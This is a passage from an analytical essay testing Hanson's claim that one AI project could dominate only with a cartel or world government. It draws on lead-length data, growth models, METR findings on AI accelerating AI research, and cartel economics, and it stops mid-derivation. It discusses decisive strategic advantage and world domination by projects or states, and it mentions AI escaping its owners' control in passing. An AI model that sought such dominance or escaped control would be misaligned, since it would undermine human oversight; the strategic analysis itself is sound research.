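# What a cartel or world government would have to do for one project to dominate a transformative technology

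## The claim that one project cannot dominate without a cartel or a world government

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long debate, in blog posts, about whether the first group to build a human-level machine intelligence could use it to overtake everyone else. In "Emulations Go Foom", posted on 22 November, Hanson wrote that "in the absence of a strong world government or a powerful cartel" it was hard to see the leader getting so far ahead of its nearest competitors as to "take over the world". "Foom" was the debaters' word for very fast self-improvement. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the post along with their comments.

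A project is an effort under one direction to build a technology, whether run by a firm, a state or a consortium. A cartel is an agreement among independent producers or states to restrict competition between them. A world government is an authority that can make and enforce rules on every state. Hanson did not define a "strong" world government, but the term most naturally means one whose rules no state can refuse and which no state can leave. The reasoning about machine intelligence would also apply to any other transformative technology, meaning one that changes the economy about as much as farming or industry did.

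*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an opposing view, the "dominance doctrine", that the first developer of a superintelligent AI could use it to stop all other AI programmes by force and so make its lead permanent. Much of the disagreement is about timing, since Hanson thinks no project would gain such a lead unless somebody had already been holding its rivals back.

### The argument, premise by premise

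Hanson worked out the claim for whole-brain emulation, a route to machine intelligence that involves scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software that thinks and works as the person would. Hanson called these emulations "bots". A bot would have little direct value if it cost more to run than a human worker, but exclusive rights to one that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars.

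A prize that large attracts competitors. As long as a project with a 1% chance of success cost a trillion dollars, nobody who controlled that much money would believe in it, because too many credible-sounding people make wild claims. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would run out of money within a decade, and the rest would learn from their mistakes, so the eventual winner would have competitors who had learned the same lessons.

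How far rivals would lag behind the leader depends on how many different ways there are to build a bot. If there were many very different approaches, rivals would have to retool before they could copy the one that worked. Hanson could not imagine that many, and he expected news of even a very expensive success to bring enormous investment into the race, so he concluded that the leader would be at most about a year ahead. This is the least supported premise, because the year is a guess based on what one economist could imagine in 2008.

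After the first working bot, the task is to make bots cheaper. Hanson expected the early savings to be large and easy, several orders of magnitude, and the later ones to be hard. A few key insights would help a lot, but most of the gain would come from many small improvements, which favours a large community over a single team. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help to build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart saw further ahead than almost anybody, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as the big one, and that these usually build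 up in a large community of makers and users. One failed team cannot establish a general rule, but this case does show that a team can be far ahead in understanding without producing more than others.

Information also leaks from the leader to its followers through staff, suppliers and products. In Hanson's comparison of the great transitions of the past, life has a vast lead over nonlife, and humans over other animals, because innovations could hardly cross those boundaries. Innovations in farming and industry leaked more, so the leads there were far smaller. Hanson thought bot projects would leak as industry does.

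A project gives away more of its secrets once it sells its product. Hanson expected some project to start selling anyway as soon as a bot cost substantially less than the wages of some profession, because the revenue would be too large to pass up. Regulators and customers might then take months or years to accept bots. Another project could take the lead in that time, since different teams might be the first to make a faithful emulation, to sell one, and to reach really low costs.

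Together, these premises imply a leader that is very rich but still has rivals. Hanson allowed for a good deal of inequality. The winner's shareholders might make trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after starting the Industrial Revolution. That is a large concession, since Britain ran the largest empire in history. But other countries copied its machines, and within about a century the United States and Germany were overtaking it in industry.

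Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, later put rough numbers on the same intuition in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage is large enough to outweigh its size. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everybody else, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. A project spending a hundred billion dollars would need a 100-fold jump. One commenter objected that the project need not outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that other people were more likely to seize a very rich firm's assets than the firm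 was to seize theirs.

In a more recent version of the claim, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if returns to extra computing power and data diminish, each step forward takes more resources from the leader than a follower needs to repeat it, and the follower can also learn from the leader's models or steal them. Even if a very advanced AI could overwhelm competitors who had only today's systems, it might not overwhelm those whose systems are one step behind.

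Hanson's argument has known weaknesses, including one that Hanson pointed out a week after the original post. If one group alone made the last breakthrough in modelling the brain, when computers were already far cheaper to run than people, Hanson wrote, it could gain enormous wealth "to use as they saw fit". If that group also believed it was in a total war, it might refuse to trade and turn the breakthrough into military power. Yudkowsky expected rapid self-improvement to produce a jump of this kind in AI. Carl Shulman, another participant, objected that copies of one loyal mind would make an unusually cohesive cartel, and that a leading state could keep the whole project to itself. The premise about selling is especially vulnerable to the second objection, since a government can fund the project itself and doesn't need early customers.

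"Hard to see how" is also weaker than "impossible". Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10%. The November post covered only emulation, and Hanson said in the comments that other forms of machine intelligence would need their own treatment. AI developers have since trained models on data instead of scanning brains, so each premise needs to be justified again.

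### A checklist for the gap between competitors

Six days before the emulation post, Hanson had published a more general tool in "Friendliness Factors". It lists fifteen factors that affect how much better the best product will be than the second best, or the average, when several firms compete to make something like the next lawnmower or mobile phone.

| Factor | What it covers | Effect on the gap |
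|---|---|---|
| Resource variance | How unequal the competitors' resources are | Widens it |
| Cumulative advantage | Past wins make the next win easier | Widens it |
| Grab it first | Some resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth | Widens it |
| Competitor count | How many are competing | More competitors bring the second best closer to the best, and leave the average further behind |
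| Competitor effort | How long they work, and how much they spend, before the result counts | Widens it |
| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens it |
| Interdependence | Firms need inputs from each other | Narrows it, because suppliers share the winner's gains |
| Information leaks | Competitors learn what the best one is doing | Narrows it |
| Shared standards | Common designs make leaked information easier to use | Narrows it |
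| Legal barriers | Law stops competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs | Widens it |
| Antitrust | Society stops a few firms from winning too much | Narrows it |
| Sharing deals | Firms own stakes in each other, form a co-operative or share values | Either way: they mind a rival's win less, and also share more |
| Niche density | Each competitor can adapt to its own niche | Lets more of them survive |
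| Quality sensitivity | Success depends strongly on quality | Makes a small gap matter more |
| Network effects | Users want the same product, whatever its quality | Can hand one product the market with no gap in quality |

Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and proposed additions, two of which bear directly on cartels and governments. One is that competitors who can make binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky venture will end up less unequal. The other is that breaking up a winner works only as well as the monitoring and enforcement behind it.

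The table also summarizes the emulation argument. Hanson expected high scores for competitor count, leaks and interdependence, and a low score for lumpy design. Anyone who wants one project to dominate has to lower the first three scores and raise the fourth.

Some rows can already be filled in for AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures competitor count with a concentration index, which is the sum of the squares of the competitors' percentage shares, so a single supplier would score 10,000. By one measure, the organisations producing frontier models, the most capable of their time, scored only about 490 in 2025. Grouped by country, the same organisations score much higher, and that score rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 sample, and American ones released 68. On this evidence, no single developer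 is close to dominance, but organisations in two countries release nearly all frontier models. Counting releases is a crude measure, though, because it gives a follower's model the same weight as the leader's.

Bostrom reasoned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if all developers had the same algorithms, or even the same source code, the main remaining difference between them would be their access to computing power and data. Openness removes some sources of a lead and makes the remaining ones more important.

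Antitrust law can stop a leader from becoming too dominant, but it can also help the leader stay ahead. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI developers from working together, and followers who cannot pool their efforts stay further behind.

### Lead, dominance, monopoly, singleton

People who argue about Hanson's claim often conflate several kinds of winning. A lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do today, and even a long lead can end. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, was one project spread over many sites, and its lead over the Soviet Union lasted from 1945 to 1949.

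A project is dominant when it supplies or controls most of the market and rivals cannot contest its position. Google has held roughly that position in web search, though other search engines exist. A monopoly in the strict sense has a single seller, and its market may be narrow. The Dutch firm ASML has a near-total monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. That monopoly does not let ASML direct the AI that other firms build with those chips.

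A cartel, unlike a monopoly, has several owners. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, sets production targets for its member states, but they still sell their own oil and can leave, as Qatar did in 2019. A strong world government would be one that no member could leave, and none has ever existed. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government. Japan and Germany both left the League in 1933.

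"Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Examples include a world government, a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, and a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured each other. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. The agency could be a democratic republic, so a singleton does not imply that a few people run everything.

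Bostrom later defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This advantage is a capability, whereas a singleton is a state of affairs, so somebody could have the advantage without ever creating a singleton. Commenters on Grace's post disagreed about whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage in 1945. One thought it might have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities before anyone could retaliate. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, army and factories in 1941 and 1942, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few more cities.

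The advantage needed to dominate also changes over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a superintelligent AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily reach that threshold.

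A firm can therefore dominate the market without having a decisive strategic advantage. It might sell nearly all the world's AI but have no army. Grace made the related point that all the copies of one AI system could together be more capable than the rest of humanity and still confer no strategic advantage, because different owners would use them for different purposes.

### What the condition does and does not imply

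Hanson claims that one project can dominate only if a cartel or a strong world government holds its rivals back. Having such a body would not guarantee dominance, since a world government could license twenty projects, break up any that pulled ahead, and make the leader share what it knew. Bostrom's singleton can likewise contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, much as a liberal democracy does.

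A cartel falls short for a different reason, which is that its members are independent by definition. Even a cartel that works perfectly gives them joint control of the market and still has several projects. For one project to dominate, the members have to merge their efforts under one direction or agree to hold back in favour of one member. Either requires much more of them than a price agreement does.

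Evidence that no cartel or world government exists, or is likely to, would therefore count against one project dominating, to the extent that Hanson's premises hold, but evidence of either would not show that dominance was coming. The claim would be false if a project came to dominate while its rivals were free to compete.

A cartel and a world government may not be the only options. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names three things that could in principle stop competitive pressure from deciding how the world develops: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. The first two roughly match Hanson's pair, if a cartel of states counts as coordination. Easy defence would let an actor safely ignore its competitors, but it would protect them equally well, so it gives no single project a way to dominate. Hanson's post mentions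 a likelier third option in passing, where the leader slows down its competition by "hiring assassins or governments". A single powerful state acting for its own project is neither a cartel nor a world government.

Whoever does the holding back, the work divides into distinct jobs, and failure at one can undo the others:

1. Bind the developers who are already capable. They have to combine or stand aside, and then resist defection, which means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain on the other members.
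2. Get legal cover, since competition law in many countries forbids just this sort of agreement.
3. Shut out entrants. New firms will want a share of the prize, and patents, network effects and acquisitions are the usual means of stopping them.
4. Keep knowledge in. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge and capability from the leader to others, goes on through staff, publications, theft and the product itself.
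5. Control an input that rivals need. The best candidates are chokepoints, inputs that few suppliers control and rivals cannot quickly replace, such as the machines that ASML makes.
6. Enforce the limits worldwide, including on outsiders, the developers and states that never agreed to them.

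## Estimating how long a lead lasts if nobody holds rivals back

A cartel or government that holds rivals back should be credited only with the time it adds to a lead, so it helps to know how long the lead would last otherwise. Hanson guessed a year at most for brain emulation. Leads in other technologies and among today's AI developers provide firmer evidence.

### How far behind followers usually are

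In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned about their development decisions and new technology. Rivals generally knew of such decisions within about 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

A rival that knows how a product works still needs time and money to make its own version. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, an imitator took 70% as long as the innovator to get from the first applied research to commercial launch, and spent 65% as much. But for about half the products, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original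 innovation, often because the innovator had practical know-how that patents do not disclose.

Together, the two studies give a rough range for the lag. If a product takes five years to develop, an average imitator who starts on launch day is three and a half years behind. An imitator who hears of the project after 18 months and starts at once could in principle finish at the same time as the innovator, but would have no finished product to copy, so the real lag should fall between zero and three and a half years. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the lag between firms using citations, and finds that the most common lag is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Both figures are near or above the top of that range, perhaps because a firm can use an idea well before it publishes anything that cites it.

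States racing for military and space technology have had leads of similar length. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a table of such races, and the dates of some of the best-known ones follow.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
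| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Some of these lags depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and a true two-stage bomb followed in 1955. The first American in space did not go into orbit, and the first to orbit flew ten months after the Soviet Union's Yuri Gagarin. Both governments also worked hard to keep secrets, so these leads were not quite unaided. Even so, no lead in the table lasted much more than five years.

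AI developers are closer together than that. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. Among American developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the strongest public model at some point since 2023. These comparisons cover only released models, so they miss any lead that a developer keeps to itself. With that caveat, six months is a reasonable round number for the gap.

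### What a six-month lag is worth

A six-month lead matters more in a fast-moving field. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A follower six months behind is therefore about 1.7 doublings behind (6 ÷ 3.6), so the leader's time horizon is roughly 3.2 times as long (2^1.7). If the leader's horizon is 27 hours, the follower's is about eight and a half.

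At the same pace, a three-month lag is a 1.8-fold gap and a one-year lag is a tenfold gap. A four-year lag, like the Soviet Union's with the atomic bomb, would be a gap of more than 10,000-fold if the trend held that long.

A 3.2-fold difference in task length doesn't mean that one model is 3.2 times as powerful as another. A model that can do a 27-hour task might be far more than 3.2 times as useful as one that can do an eight-hour task, if the longer task is the one that matters, or hardly more useful, if a person can split the task into three. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, makes the broader objection that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how many times better one is than another, so a small difference in score might reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse.

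The tasks are also mostly of one kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A leader could be 3.2-fold ahead in software and have no measurable lead in judgment, which a bid for dominance would presumably need most.

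The ratio also leaves out quantity. A follower with ten times the computing power can run many more copies of a weaker model. A follower may also have an army, and time horizons don't measure military strength.

### Feedback against diffusion

Whether a gap of this size grows or shrinks depends on two rates. Feedback, *a*, is the rate at which a lead widens itself, because the leader has better tools, more revenue and more data with which to make the next advance. Diffusion, *d*, is the rate at which followers close the gap. If *G* is the gap, then

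*dG/dt* = (*a* − *d*)*G*, so *G*(*t*) = *G*(0) × *e*^((*a* − *d*)*t*).

*G* is best measured on a logarithmic scale, where zero means parity and doubling *G* squares the ratio between leader and rival. As long as the frontier moves at a steady pace, *G* is proportional to the lag in months.

Suppose *a* is 0.3 a year and *d* is 0.5. The gap shrinks at 0.2 a year and halves every 3.5 years, so a six-month lag falls to three months over that time. If somebody cuts *d* to 0.1, the gap grows at 0.2 a year and doubles every 3.5 years, so the six-month lag becomes a year and the 3.2-fold gap becomes tenfold. These numbers only illustrate how the model behaves, since nobody has measured the rates for AI.

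In this model, holding rivals back means lowering *d*. A partly successful attempt might lower *d* only to 0.35. The lead would still fade, but it would take about 14 years to halve, which may be all the time the leader needs. Raising *a* from 0.3 to 0.7 would help the leader exactly as much as cutting *d* from 0.5 to 0.1. In these terms, Hanson claims that *d* stays above *a* unless somebody lowers it. His critics think that AI alone could raise *a* above *d*.

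### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) splits both rates into parts. The competitors are two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback in the economy widens its early lead until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance. Having this capacity for dominance does not imply an intention to use it.

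The model tracks gaps between the blocs, all in logarithms: technology quality (Δx), deployment, meaning how widely each bloc puts AI to work (Δz), hardware capacity (Δh) and, in some versions, capital (Δκ). Each gap changes over time as follows, with a prime for the yearly rate of change:

- Technology: Δx′ = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)
- Deployment: Δz′ = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)
- Hardware: Δh′ = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

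When hardware is ample, the income gap Δy equals 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz), where 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts from 3 to 24 months and then fades. After that, the outcome depends on the other parameters.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range tried, per year |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap acts on itself: negative if imitation wins, positive if better AI speeds up the building of better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
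| λz | How fast the deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much technology improves through use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How tightly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

λx does the work of *a* − *d* in the simpler model. At −0.14 the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else acted on it.

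Sytsma distinguishes four cases by whether capital moves quickly to the more productive bloc and whether hardware limits deployment. In each case, a stability condition determines whether a small gap closes.

| | Hardware is ample | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital moves fast** | The gap closes if λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ | The gap closes if λx + λh + μ < 0, λx(λh + μ) > βμ and τ > λz |
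| **Capital moves slowly** | Same conditions as above, but income takes longer to respond | Technology, hardware and capital must together damp any disturbance |

The important condition for the lead to fade is λxλz > βρ. Deployment improves the technology and better technology increases deployment, so each gap can widen the other even when both would fade on their own. Sytsma calls this feedback a development flywheel. Suppose that, on their own, both gaps fade at 0.2 a year, which makes λxλz 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the gap halves about every seven years. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gap doubles about every seven years, even though technology still leaks to the follower at the same rate.

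A leader can extend its lead even when scarce hardware stops it from deploying its AI everywhere, because a richer leader can buy more hardware, learn more from using it and become richer still. If the two fade rates are again 0.2 and the leader puts 10% of its extra income into hardware, a β of just over 0.2 is enough to make the gap grow. Sytsma compares that level of investment to wartime mobilisation. At the bottom of the range for μ, which reflects spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, the gap would not grow even with a β of 1.

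Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from these ranges. The table gives the percentage of runs with each result after 20 years, first for fast capital and then for slow.

| Head start | Conditions for closing hold | Gap widens, but income gap stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 / 23.6 | 33.8 / 37.6 | 45.8 / 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 / 22.2 | 27.0 / 33.0 | 52.8 / 44.8 |
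| 12 months | 20.6 / 20.0 | 22.8 / 34.4 | 56.6 / 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 / 20.2 | 16.4 / 21.4 | 62.0 / 58.4 |

A longer head start hardly affects whether the gap closes, but it makes a hundredfold gap more likely. To go from parity to a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the runs where the gap widened but didn't reach a hundredfold, the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average.

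About half of the runs reach a hundredfold gap, but that share depends heavily on the range chosen for λx, so it isn't a 50% forecast. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes the technology gap self-reinforcing (λx > 0) in about five runs in eight. Those runs are all unstable by construction, because λz is always negative and a positive λx makes the left side of the stability condition λxλz > βρ negative. They produce 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the other 1,500 or so runs, more than half are stable and only 82, or about 5%, reach a hundredfold gap.

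The result therefore depends almost entirely on λx, and its upper limit is a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, assumed that automated research would quadruple the pace, counted half of that as relevant, and assumed that a quarter of the advantage would survive imitation. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. Hanson would dispute the last two assumptions.

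The report also tests whether a follower could stop the leader after falling fivefold behind in income. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's ability to build more hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20 in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

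| Policy and strength | λx positive | λx negative |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

If better AI is speeding up AI research, strong denial works about a quarter of the time when the follower starts early, and much less often when it starts later. This is the reverse of Hanson's condition, because here others hold back the leader. A project that wants to dominate through slow accumulation has to stop its rivals from combining against it as well as from catching up.

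Several of the model's assumptions favour divergence. AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people never causes diminishing returns to adding more AI. Rates stay constant however large the gap becomes, although imitation brings greater gains when there is more to imitate. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but remain finite. The model also leaves out alliances, most trade, and AI that escapes its owners' control. Its results apply to blocs rather than individual projects, so even if the United States pulled a hundredfold ahead of everyone else, several American firms might still be competing with each other.

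### The case that no suppression is needed

Yudkowsky gave the most extreme reason to expect a high *a*. He argued that an AI that could improve its own design would also get better at improving it, and could go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours, too fast for any follower to copy. He also expected *d* to be low, because AIs built in different ways would find it hard to share what they had learned or use each other's improvements. Hanson replied that AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve together, with no single project responsible for all the advances.

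*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two debaters' predictions with the following 15 years or so and judges that Hanson probably did a little better. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before brain emulation, but designs converged as Hanson expected. Most developers now use one architecture, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps with language, speech and images alike. Hanson also put more weight on computing power, which drove much of the progress after 2012. This record is good evidence about *d* but only weak evidence about *a*, because until recently no AI was good enough at research for anyone to test whether it would speed up its own development.

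In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to show that one project could gain such an advantage without the sudden jump. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, as Christiano had predicted. Kokotajlo argued that at any time since about 1800, a country 30 years ahead of everybody else could have conquered the world. For example, a single ship of a new type could sink a whole fleet of old ones. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and technology companies often have leads like that. He put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

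This was also an answer to Christiano's point that no project can out-research the rest of the world. Suppose projects discover ideas and either publish or hoard them, and each can use everything published as well as its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard then has more ideas to work with than any other, even if it discovers only a small share of all ideas. Leaks would reduce this advantage, but Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

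A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in this argument and withdrew it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The original post had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times faster, a hoard of ideas that once gave a three-year lead gives a lead of about four months. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, meaning research that anyone can use, the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. Keeping a three-year lead while the world speeds up tenfold is then almost as hard as extending it to thirty years at the old speed.

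Christiano's own objection was that a firm that lets others use its technology earns revenue it can spend on developing more. A firm that keeps its technology to itself has to rely on its investors' money, and in an economy that is growing very fast, investors who were rich last year soon have too little to keep up. Another commenter pointed out that a firm can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. Leading AI developers now do much the same, so Christiano's objection is weaker than it looked in 2019. Christiano also conceded that a major *state* might well pull ahead and win a war easily, and would need less and less time to do so as progress sped up. Kokotajlo replied that a company might come to control such a state.

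In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson makes a version of the argument about whole countries. He argues that one country could become dominant through economic size alone, without attacking anyone, if growth keeps getting faster. With ordinary exponential growth, a country one year ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. But suppose output is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the number of years left before output would become infinite. When the leader has ten years left, a follower one year behind has eleven, and the leader's economy is 1.1 times as large. With one year left it is twice as large, and with one month left it is 13 times as large. Something such as land, energy or buyers would run out before output became infinite, so the open question is how large the ratio would get first.

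Kokotajlo's mistake matters here too, because a country keeps its one-year lead only if its growth comes mainly from its own output and ideas. If the follower can use the leader's technology, the lead shrinks as growth speeds up, and the ratio may never become large. So the argument is much stronger for a country that can keep its advances at home than for a firm that sells to the whole world.

### Evidence from 2026 on AI speeding up AI research

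There is now some direct evidence about *a*. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

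Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. The compute finding supports Yudkowsky's expectation that better ideas would matter more than bigger computers. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

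The estimate is uncertain, and other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders also can't check most of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks its methods would help rivals and is trying to keep its own *d* down.

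Hanson's claim depends on whether the followers are speeding up as well. If the leader doubles its pace for a year, a follower that starts six months behind and keeps its old pace ends the year 18 months behind. If the follower doubles its pace too, it needs only three months to cover the original six-month gap in capability. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic is pulling away or, as METR suggests, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

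This evidence makes a positive λx more believable than it was when Hanson wrote, and Sytsma's results suggest that a positive λx is what makes a lead hard to stop. But a doubling of pace is far from the runaway over weeks or hours that Yudkowsky described, and there is no sign yet that only one developer is benefiting from it.

The followers' lag in months is the number to watch. If progress at the frontier doubles in speed and the followers benefit equally, a six-month lag should fall to about three months. If the lag instead stays at six months, the gap in task length grows from 3.2-fold to tenfold without anyone holding the followers back.

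## Getting capable developers to combine and keeping them together

A developer three to six months behind the leader already has most of what it needs to catch up, so secrecy and patents come too late to stop it. For one project to dominate, that developer has to join the leader or agree to stand aside, and then keep the agreement even when it could gain a great deal by breaking it. Economists have studied the same problem for decades among firms that try to raise prices together.

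### Agreeing, detecting and punishing

The few large firms in an industry would earn the most in total if they acted as one monopolist. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumed they would want to and tried to explain why they so often fail. The firms have to agree on prices and outputs, sometimes for many classes of customer. Any firm can then earn more by secretly undercutting the agreed price, so the others have to detect and punish cheating. Stigler thought detection was the larger task, because once the other firms know about a price cut, they match it and the cheater gains nothing.

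Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret discount. If the cheater gives discounts to 100 customers, the rival has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one (1 − 0.99^100), and with 1,000 customers it is almost certain to. Cheaters therefore prefer to give discounts to a few large buyers. Stigler also estimated how much business a cheater could take before its rivals grew suspicious, assuming they blamed chance for losses of up to one standard deviation above normal. In an industry with four sellers, whose customers return 95% of the time, a cheater could take about 11% of its average sales from each rival if there were 20 buyers, but only 2% if there were 400.

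Stigler considered fixing market shares the most efficient remedy for secret discounts. If a member that sells more than its share has to hand over the gain to those that sold less, it has no reason to discount secretly.

Later economists treated the problem as a repeated game, which gives an exact condition for an agreement to hold. Suppose *n* identical firms share a monopoly profit of *π* per period, each earning *π*/*n* while they collude. A firm that cheats slightly undercuts the others and takes all of *π* for *T* periods before they notice. Competition then drives every firm's profit to zero permanently. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the value to a firm today of a dollar next period.

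- Colluding for ever is worth (*π*/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *π* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)).
- Cheating is worth *π*(1 + *δ* + … + *δ*^(*T*−1)) = *π*(1 − *δ*^*T*) / (1 − *δ*).

Colluding pays at least as well as cheating when 1/*n* ≥ 1 − *δ*^*T*, which rearranges to

*δ* ≥ (1 − 1/*n*)^(1/*T*).

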